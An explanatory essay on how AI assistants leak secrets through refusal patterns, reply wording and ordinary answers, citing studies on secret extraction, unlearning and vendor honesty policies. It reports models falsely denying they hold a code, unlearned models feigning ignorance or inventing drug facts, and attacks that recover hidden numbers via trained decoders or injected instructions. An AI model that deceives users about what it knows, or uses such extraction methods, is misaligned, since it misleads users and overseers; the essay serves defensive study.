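Making the timing partly random may not help much. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, study a related problem, in which an organisation selected for an audit tries to work out who reported it. They allow any one report to change the probability of any pattern of audits by no more than a small amount, δ. They prove that, under this limit, randomising the auditor's response to reports can outperform choosing organisations uniformly at random by at most δ. The auditor can therefore benefit from a report only to the extent that the organisation can detect its influence. By analogy, a developer who lets refusals depend only slightly on a secret will gain little over one whose refusals ignore it. Users also lose answers when the assistant refuses at random.

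Finally, some systems can't recognise a problem without checking the answer. "Summarise Monday's meeting" doesn't mention shops, but the summary might. A rule based on the question has to refuse all such summaries or allow them all. An output filter could block only the summaries that mention closures, but each block would suggest that closures were discussed at the meeting. If the retailer can keep the minutes of those meetings away from the assistant, the assistant's answers can't depend on them and the filter has nothing to block.

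A system that has to look at the answer can still keep track of what its refusals reveal. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes calculating everything that each refusal reveals about numerical data and including it when deciding on later questions. This could prevent several refusals from combining into a disclosure, although the database must still avoid any single refusal that exposes a value, as in the three-numbers example. The calculation works for sums, maximums and similar statistics, but nobody has an equally exact way to calculate what an assistant's refusal reveals when questions and answers can be about anything.

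### Why a trained model only approximates the rule

Developers often put a refusal rule in the assistant's instructions or train the assistant to follow one. Neither method makes the refusals independent of the secret, because a model that has the closure list can still use it when it replies.

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini instructed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to neither confirm nor deny guesses. This rule was consistent, but the model didn't follow it and refused only requests that contained a true fragment of the code.

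A model can also treat true and false claims differently when it edits an answer instead of refusing. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) tested having a model rewrite answers to remove sensitive information. The rewriting shortened answers to questions with false news premises significantly more than answers to questions with true ones. The researchers attribute this to the removal of long invented answers, which is useful. But if a system like this protected a secret, the length of its replies might help an asker tell true claims from false ones.

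The wording of refusals is just as hard to keep constant. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* describes refusals that a model writes individually, giving some context before it declines to give a useful answer. That context could depend on whether the Leeds or the Bradford shop is closing, whereas a fixed sentence would be the same for both.

A developer can't simply add Biskup's exact database method to a model, because the method has to determine whether a secret follows from everything the asker knows. Biskup and Weibert note that no procedure can always decide this in first-order logic, a standard formal language for statements about objects. Cima and colleagues use a much simpler language and still find the problem coNP-complete in general, the same class of difficulty as certifying that no prompt leaks. Their problem becomes easy when the policy's rules don't depend on each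 other in a cycle. An assistant handles questions in ordinary language from people whose knowledge nobody can list, so its developer has to choose a broad class of questions and hope it covers the important inferences.

### What a separate check on the question can do

The retailer could put a separate check in front of the model. The check would read the question and earlier replies but have no access to the closure list, so its refusals couldn't depend on which shops are closing, even if it made mistakes. It might miss an unusually worded question, but it would miss it whether the question was about Leeds or Bradford. This holds only if the developer also keeps the list out of the check's training examples, because a check trained to recognise questions about the 200 shops would have learned the list.

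The check doesn't control what happens to questions it lets through. Suppose it catches 90% of questions about closures, and the model refuses 75% of the remaining true claims and 45% of the remaining false ones. The total refusal rates are then 97.5% for true claims and 94.5% for false ones. If the asker can't tell the two kinds of refusal apart, a refusal raises the probability that a shop will close from 0.20 to only about 0.21, compared with 0.29 without the check.

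If the model's own refusals look different from the check's, the asker can ignore the check's refusals, and each of the model's still raises the probability to 0.29. An answer still lowers it to about 0.10, because only questions that pass the check get answers. An asker who finds a wording that reliably passes can use it for every shop, and the check then provides no protection. The developer should therefore make both kinds of refusal identical and, where possible, remove the closure list from the model that answers.

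The check also needs to cover enough of the conversation to detect related questions. If it runs on each message separately, it could allow one question about the Leeds lease and another about recruitment there, even though the two answers together reveal the closure. Keeping one record for all accounts would catch people who split the questions across accounts, but it could also reveal other users' questions, as in Debenedetti and colleagues' image experiment.

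## Choose what to say in place of an answer

In 1784, James Boswell asked Samuel Johnson whether an anonymous author could deny having written his own work. He was thinking of Junius, the unknown writer whose letters attacking the British government had appeared in a London newspaper more than a decade earlier. According to Boswell's *Life of Johnson* (1791), Johnson was unsure at first and wondered whether anyone would think as well of the man after a denial. But he then argued that the author could withhold what nobody had a right to ask, and that only "a flat denial" would keep the secret, because people would treat silence, hesitation or evasion as a confession. He added that if Junius had told him the secret in confidence, he would feel free to deny it for him, and asked why the author couldn't do the same for himself.

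Boswell worried that people who allow themselves to lie because of some earlier obligation will too easily persuade themselves that they have one. A second objection is that if authors may lie when questioned, a denial no longer clears people who didn't write the work. In another conversation in the *Life*, Johnson said he had suspected Edmund Burke of writing the Junius letters but believed him when he denied it without being asked. Johnson added that the case would have been different if he had asked, because a man questioned about an anonymous work may think he has a right to deny it.

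A suspect's refusal to answer looks like a confession only because the other suspects deny authorship. If they had all declined to answer, the real author could have declined too without revealing himself. He couldn't arrange for the others to do that, but a company can arrange the equivalent because it controls all of its assistant's replies.

### Six replies to one question

Suppose an employee asks the retailer's internal assistant, "Is the Leeds shop going to close?" The assistant has the confidential list of 200 shops, and Leeds is on it. It could reply in at least six ways.

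| Reply | Example | How it could leak | Is it honest? | Use to the employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | "I can't discuss the future of individual shops." | Other shops get a different reply | Yes | Little, but they know to ask elsewhere |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't discuss the future of individual shops. Your area manager handles those questions." | The reason describes the secret | Yes, if the reason is true | They know whom to ask |
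| General answer | "I can't discuss individual shops, but here is how the company consults staff before any closure." | The detail varies with the list | Yes, if it admits that something is missing | Helps them plan |
| "I don't know" | "I have no information about that." | Other shops get an answer | No | Little, and they may stop looking |
| False denial or decoy | "No, it's staying open." | The lie conflicts with another reply | No | Worse than no answer |
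| Another model | A model without the list answers from public information | Only some shops trigger the switch | Yes, if the company discloses it | Whatever is public |

Wording alone doesn't make any of these replies safe. If the assistant says "I don't know" about Leeds and "no" about Bradford, which is staying open, the employee learns as much as if the assistant had refused to discuss Leeds. The fixed refusal is the easiest to keep the same for all 1,000 shops, since a program can insert it without the model writing anything.

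Reasons are useful, but they can give away more than the refusal does. "I can't discuss closures until we announce them" suggests that there are closures to announce. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, gives an example of a similar mistake. A developer forbids the assistant to reveal its instructions "verbatim or in a paraphrased form", and a user asks to see them. OpenAI accepts the reply "I can't do that" but marks a refusal that repeats the developer's phrase as a violation, because it quotes the confidential text. A reason is safe if the company could publish it and it would be equally true of Bradford.

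The false denial protects the list only if the assistant uses it for every shop. Someone who knows that the assistant always says "no" learns nothing, so the probability that Leeds will close stays at 0.20. But an employee who believes the denial might turn down another job and then lose the one they have. Once the closures happen, everyone can see that one denial in five was false, so nobody has reason to trust the next year's denials, even for shops that are staying open. Johnson raised this problem about Burke.

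Mixing lies with refusals is worse. If the assistant denies half of the 200 closures, refuses to discuss the other half and truthfully says "no" for the 800 remaining shops, every refusal identifies a shop that will close. A "no" is unreliable too, because 100 of the 900 shops that get one (11%) will close. A decoy, such as claiming that Bradford will close instead, alarms the people who work in Bradford. The database research showed that a system that lies also has to keep its lies consistent with everything else it has told people.

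Saying "I don't know" does less damage than a denial because it misleads the employee about what the assistant knows rather than about their shop. But it may still stop them asking someone who could help. Removing the list from the assistant would make "I don't know" true.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI wants its models to be honest by default, which means they shouldn't make false statements or deliberately omit facts that would change a user's understanding. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only explicit instructions can override this default, so a model shouldn't tell even a white lie just because a conversation seems to call for it.

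Confidential information is the main exception. OpenAI tells its models to keep the developer's instructions private, to avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist, and to make sure that a refusal doesn't itself reveal what they contain. It ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. giving a good answer
2. refusing
3. lying by omission
4. lying by commission, which means making a false statement
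5. revealing confidential information

OpenAI says it prefers a lie to a disclosure because refusals can leak information, as in the door-code example. One refusal reveals little, but a determined user could guess a secret instruction word by word and treat each refusal as confirmation.

OpenAI's examples show when a model should move down the ranking. In one, the secret instruction is never to use the word "delve". If a user asks whether the instructions include that word, the model should refuse, because it would refuse whatever the instructions contained. If the user then asks whether it recognises the words "Never use the word", a refusal would confirm the guess, because the model would have answered a wrong guess normally. OpenAI prefers that the model reply that the phrase might be the start of a guideline or part of a longer quotation, which OpenAI classes as a lie of omission. If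 the user insists on a yes or no, the model should falsely answer "no".

OpenAI limits this permission to instructions that someone has explicitly marked as confidential. A model may not lie to protect instructions that it merely assumes are private. In a version of the example without the confidentiality label, the model should admit that it can't use the word "delve". OpenAI also says that prompts that would lead a model to consider lying are very unlikely in normal use.

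The same reasoning applies to dangerous information. In another example, a user describes an unnamed sequence of chemical steps, hoping the model will confirm that it makes a weapon. A refusal would confirm it. OpenAI instead wants the model to say that it isn't aware of the steps being used to make a weapon and that they sound like an industrial process. OpenAI calls this a lie of omission, but if the model recognises the steps, "I'm not aware" is a false statement. The reply also protects the information only if the model describes harmless sequences in much the same way.

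To follow these rules, a model has to work out how it would have replied to a wrong guess, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed to do in the test with the secret code. Publishing the ranking also makes a truthful "no" about confidential instructions less convincing, because anyone who has read it knows that "no" may be a permitted lie.

These rules come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* links to a later version, dated 18 December 2025, so some of the wording may have changed.

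Anthropic takes a stricter position on lying. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company calls the final authority on its vision for its Claude models, says Claude should basically never lie, even to be kind. Claude may decline to share its instructions, but claiming to have none would be a lie. It should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. The company deploying Claude can't override this requirement.

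*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes the passage on partial help. Claude need not explain why it is declining, but it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector" and make clear that it isn't helping. If it helps with only part of a task, it must not give a deliberately weaker answer while implying that it's the best it can do.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ most clearly on what a model may say when users ask which model it is. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and tells it to deflect questions about the underlying model. OpenAI accepts the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." Anthropic lets Claude use another name and decline to say which model it is, but Claude must not deny being Claude.

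The difference matters to the retailer when an employee asks, "Does your list of closures include Leeds?" OpenAI and Anthropic both accept a direct refusal. But if the assistant has already said that Bradford isn't on the list, refusing to answer about Leeds implies that Leeds is. OpenAI would then permit a denial if the retailer had marked the list as confidential, while Claude should still decline. A retailer that uses Claude therefore has to prevent the problem in advance, by making it refuse such questions about every shop or by not giving it access to the list. These precautions are also better with an OpenAI model, because a false denial may mislead employees who weren't trying to uncover the list.

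Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. In OpenAI's tests, published in March 2026, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. These scores cover the whole Model Spec, so they don't measure how well the models keep secrets or how often they lie to do so.

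### Leave out the risky detail

A general answer often serves the asker better than a refusal, and OpenAI now trains its models to prefer general answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method. Earlier training taught a model to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. This worked badly for requests with both good and bad uses. A user could get full instructions by wording a harmful request innocently, while a student whose question sounded alarming got nothing.

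Safe-completion training instead scores the reply, multiplying how helpful it is by how safe it is to set the model's reward. An unsafe reply earns little or nothing, however helpful it is. A safe reply earns more the more it helps, either by doing part of the task or by explaining what the model can't do and offering a safe alternative.

OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained this way, with its older model o3, which had learned to either comply or refuse. It also trained two experimental models that differed only in the safety method. This second comparison is better evidence, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. In both comparisons, the new method made replies safer, especially for requests with both good and bad uses, and more helpful overall. The unsafe replies that remained were less severe. These are OpenAI's own results, and they concern the harm a reply could do, not whether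 someone could compare many replies and work out which subjects the model treats as dangerous.

In principle, the level of detail in an answer could reveal as much as a refusal. In the earlier example, ten of the 1,000 procedures were dangerous. Suppose the assistant never refuses, but gives only an outline for 95% of the dangerous procedures and 5% of the harmless ones, and full instructions for the rest. The asker gets about 59 outlines, and each raises the probability that the procedure is dangerous from 1% to 16%, just as a refusal did.

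It may be harder to notice there. Replies vary in length and detail for many reasons, so the asker would need several comparable questions to recognise an outline as a restriction. On the other hand, detail can vary by degrees, and a refusal usually can't. Suppose the assistant gives a single cautious sentence instead of an outline for eight of the dangerous procedures and five of the harmless ones:

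| Reply | Dangerous procedures | Harmless procedures | Chance that the procedure is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cautious sentence | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| Outline | 1.5 | 44.5 | 3% |
| Full instructions | 0.5 | 940.5 | 0.05% |

If the assistant had given the same refusal for all 59, the asker could not have told the first two rows apart. An assistant that adjusts its caution to the danger of each procedure can therefore reveal more than one that always gives the same refusal, even though each answer is harmless on its own.

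Anthropic forbids Claude from passing off a weaker answer as its best, so Claude has to indicate that it has left something out, which makes the restriction as visible as a refusal would. OpenAI takes a similar approach in the simple case where a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The assistant should say that it can't use miles before it gives the distance in kilometres, because silently switching units would mislead the user. The exception, again, is an instruction that someone has explicitly marked as confidential.

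The remedy is to set the level of detail by subject. If the assistant gives only an outline for every procedure in a published category, and says so, the outline reveals nothing about any particular procedure. The retailer can likewise use a standard paragraph on how it consults staff. If the model instead wrote a new paragraph for each question with access to the list, it might emphasize redundancy pay when asked about Leeds and refurbishment when asked about Bradford.

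Some of OpenAI's rules still call for a yes-or-no decision on the request, particularly when the user states a harmful purpose. A model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who simply asks, but it should refuse if the person says they want to buy enough explosives to build it. The formula is in school textbooks, so the refusal doesn't protect a secret, and it doesn't reveal one either because it depends entirely on what the user wrote.

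### When a model says it has forgotten

Unlearning can make "I don't know" true, since a model that has really lost a fact can honestly say so. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether models honestly admit ignorance after unlearning. They applied nine unlearning methods to small open models, using a benchmark of questions about hazardous biology. They counted a reply as dishonest if the model confidently reconstructed the forgotten material, invented something in its place, or claimed ignorance but abandoned the claim when asked again.

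All nine methods fell short in some way. One method, IDK+AP, trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the deleted material. The models gave that reply fairly often, but they still scored well on multiple-choice questions about the same material. Their replies were false because the training had only masked their knowledge.

Other methods removed more of the knowledge but didn't train the model to respond that it lacked the information. Vioxx is a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks. When asked about it, a model altered with a method called RMU made up a description of the drug, and a model altered with another method, NPO, produced strings of repeated symbols. A false description of a medicine could do more harm than a refusal, and nothing warns the reader that it is false.

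Whenever a model declined to answer or said it didn't know, the researchers asked a follow-up question to test whether it would keep claiming ignorance. They meant to be mildly persistent, as an ordinary user might be, not to attack the model.

| Model | Declined the first time | Declined both times | Share of first refusals that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 1.9% | 1.5% | 83% |
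| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 14% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63% | 26% | 41% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 61% | 45% | 75% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64% | 63% | 98% |

Like RMU, BLUR is an unlearning method that disrupts the model's internal record of the deleted material. ReVa, the researchers' own addition, trains the model so that when the deleted subject comes up, its internal state is similar to the one it has when it declines a question. This made the refusals much more stable than training the model on the words "I don't know" did, though even the best version answered about a third of the questions.

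Multiple-choice questions revealed another kind of false ignorance. The researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, and models altered by NPO and similar methods chose it very often. But the models also chose the fifth option when it read "I like the weather in California". When the researchers shuffled the options, the NPO model picked "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18%, both close to the 20% expected from guessing. The models had learned to avoid the first four positions, so a tester who looked only at the original scores would have wrongly concluded that they could recognize gaps in their knowledge.

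An auditor can use the same checks on the retailer's assistant. If the assistant replies that it has no information about Leeds, the auditor can reword the question or ask it to pick the closing shop from a list of four. If it picks the right shop far more often than chance, that would show it has the information. Gu and colleagues used only one benchmark and didn't test whether further training could restore the deleted knowledge, so a model that passes these checks may still retain it.

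Even a true "I don't know" can reveal a deletion. In the example of the 200 authors, it would make the deleted one stand out just as a refusal did. More stable refusals would probably make Au and colleagues' search easier. As a defence, they suggest replying as the model would about an author it never learned about, but this is honest only if the model normally admits that it doesn't know such authors.

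### Hand the question to another model

A company can also pass the question to a model that doesn't have the secret. For the retailer, this would be a copy of the assistant without the closure list. It could explain the consultation process, repeat anything the company has announced, and truthfully say that it doesn't know whether Leeds will close.

AI companies hand questions to other models for a related reason, to keep risky requests away from their most capable ones. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its filters for weapons-related content could interrupt a conversation. Users could see the interruption and choose what to do next, including continuing with the older Sonnet 4, which Anthropic considered less risky. Anthropic's automatic retries also leave a record of the switch, but the record goes to the developer, who decides what the user sees.

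OpenAI was less open about a test in the same month, in which ChatGPT sent some messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to a different model from the one the user had selected. After users noticed and complained, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system decided whether to switch models for each message. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, he said, but a user who didn't ask might not have known about the switch.

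If a notice about the switch to a weaker model appears only on flagged questions, it leaks the same information as a refusal, because the user can infer that the system flagged their question. Hiding the switch is dishonest, because the user may take the weaker model's answer for the best the product can give. It also doesn't reliably conceal the flag, since the user may still detect the change from the reply's style, speed or quality.

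How the system decides to switch matters more. Suppose the retailer's main model drafts an answer and hands the question to the second model whenever the draft would reveal something from the list. Each switch then gives a clue to what is on the list, just as a block by an output filter would. If a separate check instead sends every question about an individual shop to the second model, the switch happens for both Leeds and Bradford. The retailer can then tell all its employees that a model without access to its plans answers these questions.

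## Check the answers that are still given

An assistant may refuse every question about its secret in the same way and still reveal the secret through its other answers. For example, if it avoids mentioning the secret where an answer would normally include it, the omission can be as informative as a mention.

Suppose an assistant is protecting a number from 00 to 99, and someone asks it for a long list of random two-digit numbers. The assistant chooses evenly among the other 99 and never lists the protected one.

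| Numbers listed | Other numbers still missing, on average | Chance that the protected number is the only gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | Almost none |
| 300 | 4.7 | Under 1% |
| 500 | 0.6 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 99.6% |

After 300 numbers, about five others are missing besides the protected one, so a reader has roughly six candidates instead of 100. After 1,000, the protected number is almost certainly the only gap. Its absence reveals it, even though the assistant hasn't refused anything and a search of the transcript for the number finds nothing.

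The British codebreaker Mavis Batey used a gap like this in the Second World War. The Enigma cipher machine never encoded a letter as itself. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mavis Batey dies at 92; renowned code-breaker for Britain in WWII* (2013), Batey noticed that an Italian naval message contained no L. She suspected that a lazy operator had made a test message by pressing the L key over and over, and she reconstructed the machine's inner workings from that one message.

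Real models are less regular than the assistant in the table. They list some numbers more often than others even when they have no secret, and they may occasionally list the number they are meant to withhold. An observer has to know how a model answers without a secret to see what a secret has changed.

### Recovering numbers from ordinary replies

Fairoze and colleagues measured those habits. For each of eight models, they put many different secret numbers in the prompt with an instruction to keep them private, collected the replies to harmless requests, and trained a small language model as the decoder.

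The models refused all 160 direct requests for the secret, sometimes by falsely denying that they had a code. The decoders still recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recovered 82% of four-digit secrets in full from Opus and 44% from Gemini. For Gemini's eight-digit secrets, they got 41% of the individual digits right, compared with 10% by chance.

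These are the best results from many combinations of request and decoder, so a typical attempt would do worse. In the two-digit test, the decoder had been trained on the same numbers it was tested on, which is realistic because there are only 100 of them. The four-digit result is better evidence of a general pattern, because only five of the 98 test numbers had appeared in training.

Requests for lists of random numbers leaked the most. Recipes, quizzes and short creative paragraphs revealed nothing detectable about two-digit secrets. But in a separate test with one-digit secrets and 178 requests from real users, a decoder identified Opus's secret 61% of the time, against 10% by chance, even after the researchers deleted every digit from the replies. For GPT-5.4, a decoder based on the length of the replies was right 41% of the time. Avoidance of the secret digit can't fully explain the leak,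 because the replies had no digits left.

Facts about the user leaked as well as numbers. The researchers gave Opus random selections from 15 facts about an invented user and asked it to write routine messages. Their decoder detected a fact 64% of the time when it was in the prompt, and falsely reported it about 32% of the time when it wasn't. From one email about productivity at work, it detected that the prompt mentioned two books on adoption, although the email never referred to them. A second model that looked only for facts stated in the text missed this one. The experiment covered a single user profile, and the decoder was wrong too often to establish anything about one person from one email.

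Another experiment showed that an attacker who can insert instructions into an assistant's input can make it disclose a secret in disguised form, without relying on accidental leaks.

### How far avoidance explains the leak

Fairoze and colleagues suggest that telling a model to protect a number makes it choose that number less often, and that the decoder detects the difference. They compared how often a model listed the protected number with how often it would by chance. Opus listed it 37% as often as expected by chance, or roughly four times in every 1,000 two-digit numbers instead of ten.

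The eight models ranked almost the same by avoidance as by leakage, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of that correlation came from the difference between models that leaked a lot and models that hardly leaked. Among the three models the researchers classed as leaky in this comparison, the correlation was only 0.5, which for three models is no evidence of a relationship. GPT-5.4 avoided its secret slightly more than Opus did but leaked less.

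Better evidence comes from a test whose prompt contained several numbers of the same length, only one of them secret. The decoder recovered Gemini's protected two-digit number in more than half of cases but did no better than chance on the other numbers. The leak therefore depended on the model being told to protect that number. For GPT-5.4, the leak almost disappeared when the secret was one line in a long memory file full of other numbers.

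Stronger secrecy instructions often made the leak worse. The decoder got 64% of the digits right from Opus's replies under a formal policy with numbered obligations, but 5% under a one-line instruction to keep the secret private, where guessing would get 10%. For GPT-5.4, accuracy fell from 62% to 17%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording. Each figure comes from only ten secrets, and the researchers had trained the decoder on a different wording, so it may have missed leaks under the one-line instruction.

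The formal policy also included an instruction not to confirm or deny guesses, which a developer might write to get consistent refusals. An instruction that improves the refusals could therefore increase the leak in the answers the models still give, so a developer who strengthens the wording should test both.

Fairoze and colleagues report that the decoders did no better than chance against two of the eight models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, on secrets of four digits or more. Both models hardly avoided the protected number, and a model that lists its secret as often as any other number gives a decoder nothing to detect. However, the decoders identified one-digit secrets 99% of the time from Grok 4.1 Fast and 37% of the time from GPT-5.4 nano. They also got the first digit of eight-digit secrets right more than 30% of the time for every model except GPT-5.4 nano, so Grok 4.1 Fast revealed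 some information about longer secrets too.

An output filter that deletes the protected number from every list would make a resistant model leak, because it creates the perfect gap in the first table even when the model itself has no tendency to avoid the number.

### Stories written around a secret word

A model can leak a secret word differently, by writing about its subject without naming it. Holtzman used 15 secret words, including "violin", "patience" and "invoice", then gave a second model two stories written with different secrets and asked it to choose the one that matched a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

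| Model | Told not to reveal or hint at the word | Told to avoid everything associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

With the ordinary instruction, most models wrote about things related to the secret word. When the word was "violin", Sonnet described an old stringed instrument and a woman drawing a bow across it. With the stronger instruction, Opus avoided "patience" by writing about a man smashing plates and driving too fast.

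A score far below 50% is informative because the observer can reverse the choice. If the second model picks the wrong story 91% of the time, as it did for GPT-5.4, choosing the other story would be right 91% of the time. This works only if the observer knows that the writer was avoiding the word. Telling the second model to look for conspicuous absences raised its score above 50% for only one of the five models in the table, Opus, where it reached about 60%.

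The stronger instruction did make it harder to name the word without a list of candidates. With up to 20 guesses per story, the second model named the word in 45 of 210 cases under the ordinary instruction and 2 of 210 under the stronger one. The stronger instruction might therefore protect a secret from a reader who doesn't know what to look for, but it would do less against an employee who already suspects that the Leeds shop is closing.

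One set of stories matched the missing-number example almost exactly. When told to avoid everything associated with its secret word, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, even though the word varied. The story whose secret was "lighthouse" took place in a hospital waiting room. Four or five of the 15 stories had no lighthouse setting, so the absence of a lighthouse raises the probability that a story's secret was "lighthouse" from about 7% to between 20% and 25%. This falls short of Holtzman's suggestion that an observer could identify the story by elimination.

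For short jokes, the scores stayed close to chance, between 46% and 55%. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, so its joke rarely varied with the secret. When it had no secret, it told a joke about a library all 15 times. The atoms joke could therefore suggest that there was a secret without revealing which one, although the two sets of prompts also differed in other ways. Only Llama's five-paragraph essays clearly leaked the secret, so length alone doesn't explain the difference between jokes and stories. Stories also leave the writer free to choose the setting, characters and plot.

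Secrecy instructions had a different effect here than in the number experiment. When the prompt gave the word without asking for secrecy, the second model was right 97% to 100% of the time for every model except Opus. An instruction not to reveal the word lowered that accuracy by 20 to 27 points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and by more for GPT-5.4, but made no difference for Opus. A word in the prompt already pulls a story towards its subject, so some avoidance cancels part of that pull. A number in the prompt may influence a random list much less, in which case any avoidance is visible in the list.

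Holtzman also tried a decoy, telling the model to focus on a second word instead. The decoy stays in the instructions, so users aren't given a false answer. For Llama, the rate at which the real secret was identified fell to 51%, while the decoy was identified 71% of the time. DeepSeek and Opus showed a smaller shift, and Sonnet none. In 75 attempts to name a word outright, the second model found the real secret 12 times and the decoy nine times, but never both from the same story. A decoy can therefore shift some of the leak away from the secret, but not reliably enough to protect it.

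This may all happen because a model has to process a word to avoid it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which people told not to think of something found it harder to put out of mind. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) found that forbidden concepts remained detectable in the internal activations of small open models that never named them, and slightly influenced the models' text. Detecting a concept inside a model doesn't show that a reader could recover it from its text, and Holtzman found no readable leak in the stories of models with 3 or 8 billion parameters.

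### Secrets in the prompt and knowledge from training

In both main studies, the researchers put the secret in the prompt and told the model which item to protect. They didn't test knowledge learned in training, such as how to carry out a dangerous procedure. When the secret is a short number or word, the model has one specific thing to avoid, and an observer can compare all the possible values. Hazardous knowledge consists of many connected facts, and a general instruction to be careful doesn't single out any of them. Fairoze and colleagues say that their decoder would have nothing to read from such an instruction.

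A model trained to refuse a dangerous subject might also write about it less often in stories or lists of examples. Like refusals, that could reveal which subjects its developer restricts, but it wouldn't necessarily let anyone reconstruct the withheld details. The studies also don't cover secrets such as a list of 200 shops, which is longer than a code and affects many possible answers.

To prepare the attack on numbers, the attacker also has to know which model is in use and how many digits the secret has, then pay for thousands of requests. For two-digit secrets, the researchers' full set of requests cost about $7 on the cheapest leaky model they priced and about $520 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacker pays only once, because a decoder trained on a public model can work against anyone who uses that model in a similar way.

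### Keep the secret out, then test what remains

The most reliable protection is to keep the secret out of the model's context, which is everything the model processes when it writes a reply. An assistant that schedules visits doesn't need the door code, and one that writes the retailer's staff newsletter doesn't need the closure list. If one task requires a secret, the developer can give that task its own conversation and supply the secret only there.

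If the secret can't be removed, the developer should test ordinary answers as well as refusals. The auditor can reuse the two copies from the matched-pair test, each with a different closure list, and give both the same everyday requests. If a classifier trained on some of the replies can identify which copy wrote the rest, the replies depend on the list. To check the test itself, the auditor can retrain the classifier with shuffled labels, which should reduce its accuracy to chance unless something is wrong with the test.

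The requests should let the assistant choose among the items it might be protecting. Suppose managers often ask for ten shops to use as examples in training material, and the assistant picks at random but avoids the 200 that will close. An auditor who knows the closure list would notice quickly. Three replies name 30 shops, and if the assistant ignored the list, the chance that none of the 30 would be on it is only about 0.1%.

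An employee without the list would need far more replies, but could eventually recover it. After 400 replies, the shops that had never appeared would be all 200 that will close and only about five of the 800 that will stay open, so more than 97% of the missing shops would be closing. Real assistants name some shops more often for other reasons, such as size or fame, so the auditor needs the second copy for comparison.

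The auditor should repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model, because newer versions may leak more. The second model matched stories to secrets 59% of the time for the smallest version of Gemma 3 and over 80% of the time for the two larger ones. Fairoze and colleagues also found that the leak grew during the training of OLMo 3, an open model whose intermediate versions are public, although the earliest version already leaked.

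If the test finds a leak and the secret can't be removed, the developer can have an ordinary program without access to the closure list pick the ten shops instead of the model. The program would choose Leeds as often as any other shop. The assistant would then have to pass on the selection unchanged, because replacing Leeds would bring the gap back.

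## Count what consistent refusal costs in helpfulness

Suppose a drug company plans to stop making 40 of its 400 medicines and wants to keep the list confidential until it has arranged alternatives. Its public assistant gets one question about each medicine, such as "Are you going to stop making my blood-pressure tablets?" If the assistant refuses only the 40 questions where the answer is yes, each refusal reveals that the answer is yes. If it refuses all 400, the refusals reveal nothing about any particular medicine, but 360 people don't get a truthful "no".

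Some of the people an assistant refuses need the answer. A patient who has read a false rumour about their tablets might skip doses to make them last, and an assistant that refuses all such questions can't correct the rumour.

The company loses nine harmless answers for each answer it protects. The cost changes with the width of the class:

| What the assistant refuses to discuss | Refusals | Refusals about medicines that are staying | Chance that a refused medicine is on the list |
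|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 medicines on the list | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| All 100 heart medicines | 100 | 60 | 40% |
| All 400 medicines | 400 | 360 | 10% |
| All 400, with four related questions about each | 2,000 | 1,800 | 10% |

The second row assumes that all 40 medicines on the list are for the heart. A rule covering only heart medicines saves 300 answers, but it may also reveal where the company plans to cut. The last row applies to a company whose answers about prices or packaging could also reveal the plan.

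The company should adopt the rule before it has anything to hide, so the rule also blocks harmless answers in months when there is nothing to protect. If the company gets 400 questions a month but has a list to protect for only three months of the year, it refuses 4,800 questions a year to protect 120 answers, losing 39 harmless answers for each one protected.

The loss of helpfulness also depends on who is asking. If 1% of the askers are competitors or investors trying to discover the list, about 356 of the 360 unnecessary refusals go to people with ordinary reasons for asking. If half are trying to discover it, the number falls to 180.

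### A limit on the average leak

The company might accept a small leak in return for giving more answers, but it would need a way to measure the leak. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* proposes a measure called impermissible information leakage, based on how much more strongly an asker believes the correct answer to a forbidden question:

leak = probability afterwards × log(probability afterwards ÷ probability before)

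With natural logarithms, a reply that raises someone's confidence in an answer from 45% to 100% leaks about 0.8, and one that raises it from 45% to 54% leaks about 0.1. The formula multiplies by the final probability because otherwise a ninefold rise from 0.1% to 0.9% would count as much as one from 10% to 90%, even though only the second leaves the asker fairly sure of the answer.

The measure ignores conclusions the asker is allowed to reach. Telling a patient that they will keep their tablets is therefore not a leak, but refusing to answer the next patient could be.

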